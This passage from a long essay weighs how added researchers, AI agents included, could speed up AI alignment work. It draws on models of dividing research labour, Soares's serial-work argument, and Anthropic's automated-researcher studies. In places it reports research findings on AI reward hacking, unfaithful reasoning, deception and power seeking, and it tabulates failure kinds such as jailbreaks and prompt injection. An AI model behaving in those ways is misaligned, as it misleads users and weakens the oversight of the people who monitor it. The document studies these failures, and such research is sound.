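Benson-Tilsen advises beginners to work mostly on full proposals. Someone who designs only one component can assume that another component will deal with the hard part, and whoever designs that other component may assume the same. He suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else for a while, inventing one or two more, and then breaking those along with some from the literature. He advises beginners to do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would.

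After a failure, he wants people to generalise much further than feels safe. Someone who finds that a chess-playing AI is too simple to teach them much about minds should consider whether the same is true of anything that isn't like a mind. They should then try to refute that general claim. In the example with the 20 approaches, this is how one failure lets a team drop a whole family of approaches. But a mistaken generalisation can lead people to drop the one family that works.

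Benson-Tilsen warns that he gives his advice without evidence, and he does not know whether his mentoring has succeeded. He would also rather people stop AGI development than work on alignment. But breaking proposals takes few resources, and it is probably the quickest way for a newcomer to learn why the obvious ideas fail.

### How scientists divide their effort

Philosophers of science have modelled how a community should divide its researchers among rival approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, which is the more promising method, or guess and build toy models. Each chemist sensibly chooses the more promising method, so nobody tries the other. If the structure can be found only by building toy models, the chemists never find it.

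In the simpler version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ belongs to the more promising method and p₂ to the other. Take 100 chemists, p₁ = 60%, p₂ = 30% and k = 0.05.

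| How the chemists choose | X-rays | Toy models | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the better method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| A planner takes the best split | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Everyone chases a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

The last row comes from an argument by Kitcher. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all 100 on X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to toy models has a 1.5% chance. Others follow until nobody can improve their chances by switching, and the chemists end up divided between the methods almost as well as if a planner had assigned them. Strevens (2003) uses similar reasoning in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* to explain why scientists give all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that this rule can spread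 effort across research programmes in a way that benefits society.

Some methods produce no results until enough people work on them. Kitcher found that a large community can then get stuck on its current method, because one person who switches alone achieves nothing and so has no reason to switch. A laboratory director can solve this problem by moving a whole group at once. Ten alignment researchers who start on a neglected idea together may therefore achieve more than ten who try it one at a time and each find it hopeless.

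Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Chemists can award a prize for the right structure, but nobody can yet tell whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence. Alignment researchers therefore get credit for things people can judge now, such as publications and working demonstrations. These incentives will spread researchers across the topics that produce such things, which may not be the topics that matter.

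### When sharing results does harm

Sharing a failure helps if the idea is bad, but if the idea is good and the test was unlucky, everyone may abandon it after hearing of the failure. The philosopher Kevin Zollman began studying this danger in computer simulations in 2007. His simulated researchers choose between an old method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old method's rate, but they can't tell whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of the method she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of her contacts.

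Only people who use the new method produce evidence about it. If a run of bad luck persuades everyone to go back to the old method, that evidence stops and the mistake becomes permanent. One unlucky batch can sway the whole group when all the researchers see all the results. If they are instead connected in a ring, so that each hears from only two neighbours, some of them usually keep using the new method, and the group is slower but reaches the right answer more often.

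In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) used a later version of the model and got the same benefit from researchers with extreme starting beliefs, who are slow to change their minds. When he combined extreme beliefs with poor communication, the researchers never agreed on the truth. He concluded that a community needs variety for a while and then has to give it up.

The advantage of poor communication shrank quickly when the new method was made slightly better. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below 2% once the new method worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. With the original 50.1% and a hundred researchers, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds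 on average. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

Poor communication helped only where learning was hard because there were few researchers, each round produced little data and the methods were difficult to tell apart. Temporary variety was needed in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. They suggest better ways of getting it than hiding data, such as having some stubborn or exploratory researchers, and demanding more evidence before anyone gives up on an idea.

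Learning seems hard in alignment, especially in agent foundations, which has a dozen or so people at known organisations. But the field may not have time to learn as slowly as researchers connected in a ring do. It would do better to publish its failures in full while a few people continue working on ideas that others have dropped. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when most geologists rejected it on apparently rigorous grounds.

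### Small teams and new directions

There is also some evidence that small groups are more likely to start something new. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored how disruptive each work was on a scale from −1 to 1, with a higher score if later works tend to cite it without also citing the earlier works it built on. For example, if six of ten later papers cite only the new work, two cite both the new work and its predecessors, and two cite only the predecessors, the score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4.

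Smaller teams tended to score higher, and larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so unusual people's preference for working alone doesn't fully explain it.

This supports giving ten newcomers some independence, but it doesn't show that ten people will probably find something important. The data are observational, and citations measure how later authors used a work, not whether it was right. The small teams' papers also tended to draw on older ideas and to get attention later, if at all, which is a drawback for a field with a deadline. Team size is also different from field size, since a large field can consist of small teams.

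### Why a larger field may pull the same easy threads

The theorist John Wentworth thinks the field's growth has mostly produced more work on easy problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, he compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether those results make humanity safer. When this happens across a whole field, the field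 fills with researchers like Bob.

The effect can be fast. Suppose 100 people join the field every year, and the first 100 split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, 80% of the people on the easy problem stay, but only 20% of those on the hard one do. Later newcomers copy the people who stayed.

| Year | People in the field | People on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
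| 2 | 150 | 30 |
| 3 | 202 | 12 |
| 4 | 254 | 4 |

The field more than doubles while work on the hard problem almost disappears. These retention rates are invented, and Wentworth grants that the outcome would be the same if the easy problem were the one that mattered. His model explains why easy work would come to dominate regardless of its value, and he leaves the argument that it has little value to other posts.

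Wentworth adds that companies select in the same way. The head of an AI company who wants to build AGI first will hear from some safety researchers that racing is incompatible with safety, and from others whose views might just permit it. He adopts the second view as company policy, in an even more convenient form. Individual researchers also avoid hard problems before any selection takes place. In Wentworth's example, a researcher, Carol, briefly wonders how to solve ELK without trusting the sensors at all. She sees no way to begin, so she returns to something easier and afterwards finds a reason why it is useful.

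Agent foundations makes up a shrinking share of AI safety papers, as Wentworth's model would predict. But we would also expect this if language models had simply given researchers better things to study.

### The case for tractable work

One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* agreed that much alignment research is streetlighting but thought Wentworth had proved too little. The commenter noted that critics of neural networks used to say these systems only matched patterns and made no progress on real intelligence. At least 90% of AI papers were indeed useless for building AGI, the commenter guessed, but the field still advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which work becomes popular, not how much of it is bad. The commenter answered that AI had the same problem, since the early papers on scaling up language models drew little attention at first.

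This is a good answer to the claim that a field with bad incentives can't succeed. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because larger language models visibly performed better, and that eventually mattered more than fashion. Researchers have no comparable way to show that one alignment method would work on a superintelligence and that a popular one wouldn't. Even so, Wentworth conceded that with about ten times as much time as there seems to be, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems.

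Groups that concentrate on the hard problems have their own biases. Another commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, praised its contributions but thought it had become something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research.

Experiments on present-day models have also exposed important problems, and a reader of Benson-Tilsen's advice listed several. Researchers found that a model trained on tasks where it could cheat became misaligned more generally, unless they presented the cheating as acceptable. They found that many kinds of narrow training, even on aesthetic preferences, can cause broad misbehaviour. They also found that training on a model's final answers can make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. In each case, someone noticed odd behaviour in a system they could test and followed that lead.

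Benson-Tilsen agreed that some of this was good research, and said that making the dangers obvious might be worth more than alignment research because it could help slow AI development. But he did not think the research brought anyone much closer to aligning an AGI. He compared the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon. He said most current work was like drawing better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye, while some interpretability research was more like learning to grind stone, which might one day lead to lenses and telescopes.

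Experiments on weak systems are better at refuting proposals than at confirming them. One model that becomes misaligned after harmless-looking training is enough to refute the claim that such training is safe, but good behavior in a hundred models does not show that a superintelligence would behave well. Tractable work can therefore rule out families of approaches, which makes the remaining ones more valuable, but researchers still have to work on those.

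Wentworth would look for such people among physicists. He thinks getting anywhere on the core problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and he would like these people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. This is his impression from meeting researchers, and nobody has tested it. To find out who can contribute, Benson-Tilsen suggests paying newcomers to investigate the problem from scratch for one to four years. For ten people, that means 10 to 40 person-years before anyone knows whether they can contribute. He has also suggested a part-time version to about ten people, in which they keep a job and spend five hours a week on original alignment research. He doesn't know whether it has worked for any of them, and he suspects that people who try it usually adopt their employer's opinions.

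## Why more researchers may not shorten the wait

Ten able newcomers working on a neglected problem bring a solution closer only if they can divide the work. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that the most important alignment work cannot be divided. He was responding to researchers who defend building more capable AI systems by saying that their work helps alignment even more, and he used a toy model to show what he thought was wrong with that trade.

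### Soares's toy model

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into 180 five-year pieces and work on them all at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Within each of these, every step depends on the one before, so a second person cannot speed it up.

With 184 people, one on each piece, the short pieces are ready in year 5 and the long ones in year 25. Forty people can also finish all the pieces by year 25 if four of them take the long pieces and the other 36 each complete five short pieces in a row.

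| People | Years until everything is finished |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 184 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 25 |

Ten extra people halve the wait if ten are already at work, but they save nothing if there are already forty.

Soares suggested that, more realistically, the short pieces would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. At that rate, twenty people do the work of one fully productive researcher, and the 620 technical staff in McAleese's count would need 29 years to finish the short pieces. If the field kept growing by 21% a year, it would finish them in about ten years and then have to wait another 15 years for the long ones.

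Suppose that AGI is 26 years away, so the long pieces would be finished a year before it arrives. Someone then makes a discovery that brings AGI forward by two years but also completes all 900 person-years of short pieces. Soares called losing two years in this situation "a death sentence". AGI would arrive in year 24, when researchers had done 996 of the 1,000 person-years and still had no solution.

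Nobody knows when AGI will come, and a two-year delay changes the outcome only if AGI arrives in the two years after the work would otherwise have been finished. If there is a 6% chance of that, the discovery lowers the chance of a timely solution by 6 percentage points. The short pieces it completes don't make up for this if others would have finished them in time anyway.

Small groups can make more difference in this model than it first appears, because somebody has to start each long piece, even though a second person cannot speed it up. If nobody takes up the fourth long piece until year 10, the work ends in year 35. One newcomer who starts on it today saves ten years, while thousands of people working on the short pieces would save none. But this newcomer would have to recognise an important long piece that nobody is working on, and then either stay with it for 25 years or hand it over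 without losing progress.

### Theories of minds and observations of behaviour

Soares's main example of serial work is the search for a theoretical understanding of minds, including the right concepts for thinking about them. His main example of parallel work is studying an AI system that already exists. If developers built systems that people could comprehend, and had good tools for looking inside them, many researchers could gradually work out what such a system was thinking. He doubted that this would happen in practice. He thought most alignment research falls between these two examples and is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, since many people can test different behaviours at the same time.

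In theoretical research, later questions depend on earlier answers. Soares found it hard to imagine anyone arriving at Einstein's general relativity, or at Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, unless a researcher withdrew for several years to rework the concepts.

Soares also suspected that a field may need new people. In his reading of history, researchers often build a field around concepts that are subtly wrong. Their students learn the technical tools well enough to notice the remaining confusions and are young enough to find another way to see the problem. He saw this pattern in mathematical analysis, the mathematical study of mathematics, and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a huge and prestigious field would struggle to complete them in five years. He considered the 25 years in his model optimistic.

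Quantum physics partly fits the idea that new theories need a younger generation. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg published the first version of quantum mechanics 25 years later, aged 23. But Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he published an equivalent version the following year. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915 and replaced his own earlier ideas along the way. These cases are better evidence that deep theory takes years of consecutive work than that it takes new people. Soares also picked them from memory, and a search for theories that came together quickly might find some.

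### Whether alignment is more like mathematics or engineering

One reader objected that all Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, which is almost uniquely serial among human activities. The reader wrote that engineers can usually divide their work much more easily, and cited the rapid technological progress of wartime.

Another participant replied that the choice of examples was no coincidence. Nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve, even in principle, so it is far from a well-specified engineering problem. Once someone invents a framework that explains how to do it, many engineers could work in parallel on building and testing it and making small improvements.

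The atomic bomb supports both sides of this exchange. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938 and tested a bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later. But quantum mechanics was already more than a decade old when they began. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which is about how people could tell that a "Manhattan Project" for AGI had become feasible, lists some of the conditions under which money can speed up research. It helps if researchers can try several approaches at once and if tests give quick results. Research is generally harder to speed up when its sub-problems have to be solved in order. Alignment researchers have several approaches to try, but no quick and decisive test.

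A recent mathematics experiment suggests how well work divides once the conceptual part is done. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes AI agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On one known theorem, agents working in parallel finished sooner than agents working in sequence, but used no less computation. Both groups started with correct Lean versions of every definition and theorem statement. Alignment theorists are still looking for the right definitions, and that search is a large part of their work.

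### Whether anyone can tell which work is serial

Soares's advice to protect serial time is most useful if people know which work is serial. The reader who contrasted mathematics with engineering also pointed out that people may not know this. Funders and institutions make mistakes, and researchers may need to do a lot of parallel research to discover which problems come first.

In interpretability, for example, thousands of people could examine different parts of a model at once, but someone first has to work out how to interpret that type of model, and each such finding builds on the last. Some of these findings may also have to wait for better AI. One reader pointed out that people can interpret most of the patterns in larger networks trained on photographs, but not those that small networks learn from images of handwritten digits. Researchers limited to the small networks might have learned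 little from more years of study.

This complicates Soares's case, because an advance in AI could use up serial time while also making the next serial step possible. People who accept his distinction could still disagree about how capable a system must be before studying it justifies the years lost.

Another reader thought the total time before superintelligence mattered less than the time between when people understand the basic shape of the technology that will lead to AGI and when it becomes strongly superhuman. The reader guessed that each doubling of that period was worth 0.5% to 1% of the future, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 microdooms, and that keeping the systems in use close to the limit of what is technically possible might help lengthen it. Someone else replied that the period was probably negative, since people would build a superintelligence before they understood what it consisted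 of.

Building AGI may also require long stretches of work that must be done in sequence. If it does, researchers who work only on the parallel parts of AI development hardly bring AGI closer, and the trade that Soares criticized does less harm. The speed of AI progress since 2022 suggests that few such stretches remain.

### Getting by without a complete theory

Soares's arithmetic also depends on the long pieces being necessary. Another of his readers suggested that a craft of alignment might be enough, meaning methods that people have found to work on systems up to a certain level, without a theory of why. Developers could use the systems they had aligned to improve the craft before they built anything more capable. If the craft always stayed ahead of the systems being built, which the reader called "alignment escape velocity", nobody would need to finish the theory first.

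This works only if AI improves gradually enough for the craft to keep up. The reader expected at least a few years between an AI as capable as a dull person and one as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, and longer before AI became strongly superhuman. Companies also have to refrain from building systems more powerful than they know how to align. Soares expected only a handful of years after the first rudimentary AGI, and he had little confidence that people would use them well.

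Yudkowsky has written that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He and Soares doubt that current methods will meet even that standard. Anyone who expects them to has little reason to worry about the pieces of research that take 25 years, since those would be improvements to make later.

If Soares is right, the ten newcomers might achieve more by delaying AGI than by doing research. A two-year delay gives two more years to every long piece of research, including those that nobody has identified.

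### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for how much they gain by speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction f of the work goes S times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science. If 40% of the work goes 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times faster. Even an infinite speedup of that 40% would raise the figure only to about 1.67, because the other 60% takes as long as before.

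In Soares's model, the work would take one person 1,000 years and an unlimited number of people 25 years. Adding people can therefore speed it up by at most a factor of 40, and the first forty people are enough to reach that limit.

The formula is reliable for a computer program because engineers can measure which parts run in parallel, but nobody can measure this for alignment research. The slow part of research can also change during the work, for instance when a new instrument replaces years of calculation. Duraisamy himself calls the analysis simplistic. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models how far AI can speed up research as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are, which he treats as varying by field.

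### Duplicated work in models of economic growth

With Amdahl's law, twice as many workers do the parallel part in half the time. Researchers rarely manage that, because some of them make the same discovery or spend time on work that another group has already made unnecessary. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones included this in a model of economic growth. In a common notation,

speed of progress = δ × L^λ × A^φ

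where L is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology and δ is a constant. The power λ lies between 0 and 1 and captures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as fast, so a result that would have taken ten years takes about seven. Halving the wait would take four times as many people. The other power, φ, describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier ideas make later ones easier, and negative if the easy ideas go first.

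The effect of ten newcomers depends on how many people they join. If we ignore changes in A, and assume that the newcomers are as good as the people already there, they speed up progress by these amounts:

| Ten newcomers join | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 620 technical staff | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 12 people in agent foundations | 83% | 35% |

At a power of 0.5, they would shorten a 20-year project by about two months in the field as a whole and by about five years in agent foundations. The five-year figure is probably too high, because it depends on people being able to divide the work in agent foundations, which Soares considers the most serial part of the field.

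Economists have no agreed value for λ, and nobody has estimated it for alignment. It is hard to measure because duplication and the growing difficulty of research look alike in historical data. In Jones's formula, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate

g = λn / (1 − φ)

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%. Then λ / (1 − φ) must be one quarter. λ could be 1 and φ −3, which would mean that researchers never duplicate each other's work but ideas get harder to find very quickly. Or λ could be 0.5 and φ −1, which would mean that a lot of work overlaps and ideas get harder to find more slowly. Both give the same long-run growth, but suddenly doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 100% in the first case and by 41% in the second.

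People who study whether AI could rapidly improve itself mostly need the combined figure, so they try to estimate it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. But estimating what ten more people would achieve next year requires λ by itself.

The formula also has no minimum time, so it implies that enough researchers could complete any project in a day. With λ at 0.5, the field could compress 20 years of work into one year with 400 times as many people, or about 250,000. Compressing it into one day would take about 33 billion, which is more people than exist.

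### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Phil Trammell, who heads the economics team at the research institute Epoch AI, thinks economists should drop this assumption. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory where robots make robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over.

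He therefore adds a second quantity to the usual model. Raw research inputs, R, are the researchers and computing power available. Parallelization technology, P, is whatever allows people to divide research, coordinate it and put the results back together, such as an accurate simulator on which engineers can test many changes to the factory at once. The scarcer of the two sets the limit:

effective research inputs = min(R, P)

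Suppose a field has the tools and organisation to use 700 researchers productively. If it has 620, ten more would all help, but if it already has 700, they would add nothing until someone raised that limit, which is itself a research problem. In Jones's formula, by contrast, an extra researcher always adds something, however little.

Trammell built the model to study what happens once AI can do all AI research. Better software then lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and he distinguishes three cases.

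An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Each time technology doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much research, but the number of automated researchers quadruples. The first doubling takes a year, and the ceiling starts equal to the number of researchers.

| With each doubling of technology, the ceiling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | What follows |
|---|---|---|
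| quadruples | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Progress explodes within 24 months |
| triples | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | Progress explodes within 36 months |
| doubles | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Growth stays exponential |

In the first case, the ceiling keeps up with the number of researchers, so it makes no difference. In the second, it rises faster than technology but more slowly than the number of researchers, so the explosion still comes, but later. In the third, it rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, so automation may make growth faster than before, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. These explosions are mathematical, and physical limits would eventually stop a real one.

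Other economists have modeled explosive growth without such a ceiling. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in their model became infinite within six years, and bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI automated tasks fast enough. Trammell's ceiling could still apply after AI had automated every task, because the automated researchers might be unable to divide the work.

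#### Waiting for experiments and coordinating thought

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be split perfectly into parallel work. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations have to wait for the results of others. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each takes as long as before unless the company gets faster chips or makes another technical improvement. The second is that researchers have to coordinate their thinking. They need to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine what they find. Trammell thinks AI agents may coordinate much more easily than people, but still not without limit.

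A group that is waiting for training runs needs faster runs, while a group whose members keep repeating each other's work needs better communication. Theoretical alignment work involves little waiting for experiments, but it has a third kind of delay, which Soares had in mind. One person may have to think through a set of concepts for years before anyone can ask the next question. Trammell's discussion of coordination doesn't really cover this, because no one can divide up steps that don't exist yet.

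His model gives little reason to think that ten more alignment researchers would be wasted. He believes that a lack of researchers and other inputs has usually held back technology more than a lack of ways to divide the work. He expects the ceiling to matter when the research population grows extremely quickly, as it could with AI. A dozen people in agent foundations are unlikely to have reached it, unless the work is so serial that only a few people can work on it at a time.

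The ceiling could also help alignment indirectly by slowing AI companies down, which would delay superintelligence and give theorists more serial time. But companies have strong reasons to raise the ceiling for their own research, and tools for running many experiments at once would be less useful to a theorist looking for the right concept.

#### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far the ceiling moves. Fixing the time separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a long project.

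He suggests the problem of making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a public contest of this kind, in which contestants try to train a model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. By April 2026, the contest's long public record of improvements included four recent ones credited to AI agents.

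Researchers could also use this record for another test that Trammell proposes, which is to check whether the past improvements work independently of one another. If they do, different people could have found them all at the same time. If some work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

Alignment researchers could try something similar with their own history, by asking which earlier results the discoverers of each useful result needed. The answers would be much less certain, because alignment theorists have no agreed score like the training times contestants can measure, and they often disagree about whether a result was progress.

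### Speeding up the theorists

People who accept Soares's argument have suggested ways to speed up serial work. Nobody has measured whether any of these methods works for alignment theory, so the case for each rests on personal experience and examples from elsewhere.

The simplest way to speed up the long pieces is to relieve the theorists of everything else. Assistants could do their paperwork, find literature, cook and mow the lawn. If a theorist spends half of each working week on the problem and helpers raise this to three-quarters, a piece that would have taken 25 years takes about 17. On these numbers, a few assistants for the people on the long pieces would save more time than any number of researchers added to the short ones. The gain would be smaller if good ideas need time to mature, or if the theorist can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day.

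Someone else proposed paying tutors in advanced mathematics and computer science to be on call, so that researchers can ask an expert instead of spending weeks finding an answer. Einstein got this kind of help in 1912 from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who pointed him to the geometry he needed for general relativity. This probably saved Einstein a long search, but he still took three more years to find the right equations.

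Theorists may also work faster in pairs. One commenter with a background in academia guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each other more productive, since they have to see a new problem in a similar way and also get on well. At those rates, ten new researchers may well include no such pair. But newcomers can also pair with existing researchers, so adding ten people to a group of twelve raises the number of possible pairs from 66 to 231. If the pairs are independent, ten newcomers to a group that size in agent foundations would raise the chance of at least one productive pair from 28% to 69% at the higher rate, or from 6% to 21% at the lower one. Researchers would have to meet and try working together to find out whether they were such a pair.

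The same commenter suggested teams of four: a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, who would prevent burnout and keep the others from going in different directions. The commenter proposed a hundred or a thousand such teams, assuming perhaps 1% would succeed. A thousand teams would need 4,000 people, more than six times McAleese's count of technical staff. The person who had asked for ideas liked the proposal but did not think it answered the question, since each team would still have to go through all the steps in order.

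Many teams can still save time if some finish the steps faster than others. Soares's long pieces all take exactly 25 years, but suppose each takes anywhere from 15 to 35 years, with every length equally likely. With one attempt at each of the four pieces, the slowest takes 31 years on average. Ten independent attempts at each reduce that average to just under 19 years. No number of attempts can bring it below 15, the same kind of floor as in the earlier formula for the first success. Ten attempts also save very little time if the same missing concept is holding them all up.

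A more distant idea is to make people smarter. One of Soares's readers thought that highly enhanced adults could exist in 30 years, although the most promising projects were badly short of money. Most of that time is serial, because adding researchers doesn't speed up pregnancy or childhood. Thirty years is also longer than any of the pieces in Soares's model.

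## Whether AI agents can supply the missing researchers

Raising or training better researchers takes years, but a company can start a thousand AI agents as soon as it has the chips to run them. An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task with little supervision. It can read papers, write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. If agents can do alignment research, the small number of people in the field may no longer limit its progress.

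Anthropic published a version of this proposal in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that the field has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Anthropic also argued in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that AI models now help to develop their successors, so alignment may fall behind unless these models speed up alignment research too.

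### What agents change and what they leave

Agents are cheap. Those in the April study cost about $22 an hour each, including the computing power for their experiments. They also skip the roughly five years of training that johnswentworth estimated most people need. Trammell points out that a new copy of a model can start with everything an existing copy has learned, and can read that copy's code and experiment logs. Agents can also record every failure, which human researchers seldom do.

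AI agents might shorten even work that people cannot divide. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces of work consists of 20 years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. A second person would not shorten it, but an agent that thinks just as well and ten times as fast would finish in 2 + 5 = 7 years. If the work were purely theoretical, the agent would need only two and a half years. For alignment theory, the speed of agents is a better reason than their number to expect them to help, but this assumes that they can do the conceptual work at all.

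People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. If human checking makes up a tenth of a project and agents do the rest, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold, however many agents there are.

### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues asked their agents to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. People may face a similar task when they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

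performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000 in total. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another leading method on one of Anthropic's production models, it raised the score by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspected they had applied it badly, but also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

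### The August study of ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request when a trick disguises it |
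| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it has the knowledge to recognise as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
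| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing |

The first version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revision drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and posted the result to a forum the other four could read. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a monitor had to approve their code before it ran.

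Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. On each of them, Chen and colleagues calculated

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

and then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is only 33%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

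The agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap across the ten failures, according to Anthropic's summary. For every failure, the leading method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. The result covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

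#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in technical AI safety. The recruits submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The recruits earned $150 an hour, while the language model behind each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting graphics processors.

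Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an equal contest. The people submitted an idea once and could not see its score and try again. The agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which inflates it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' advantage may have come largely from being able to try many versions.

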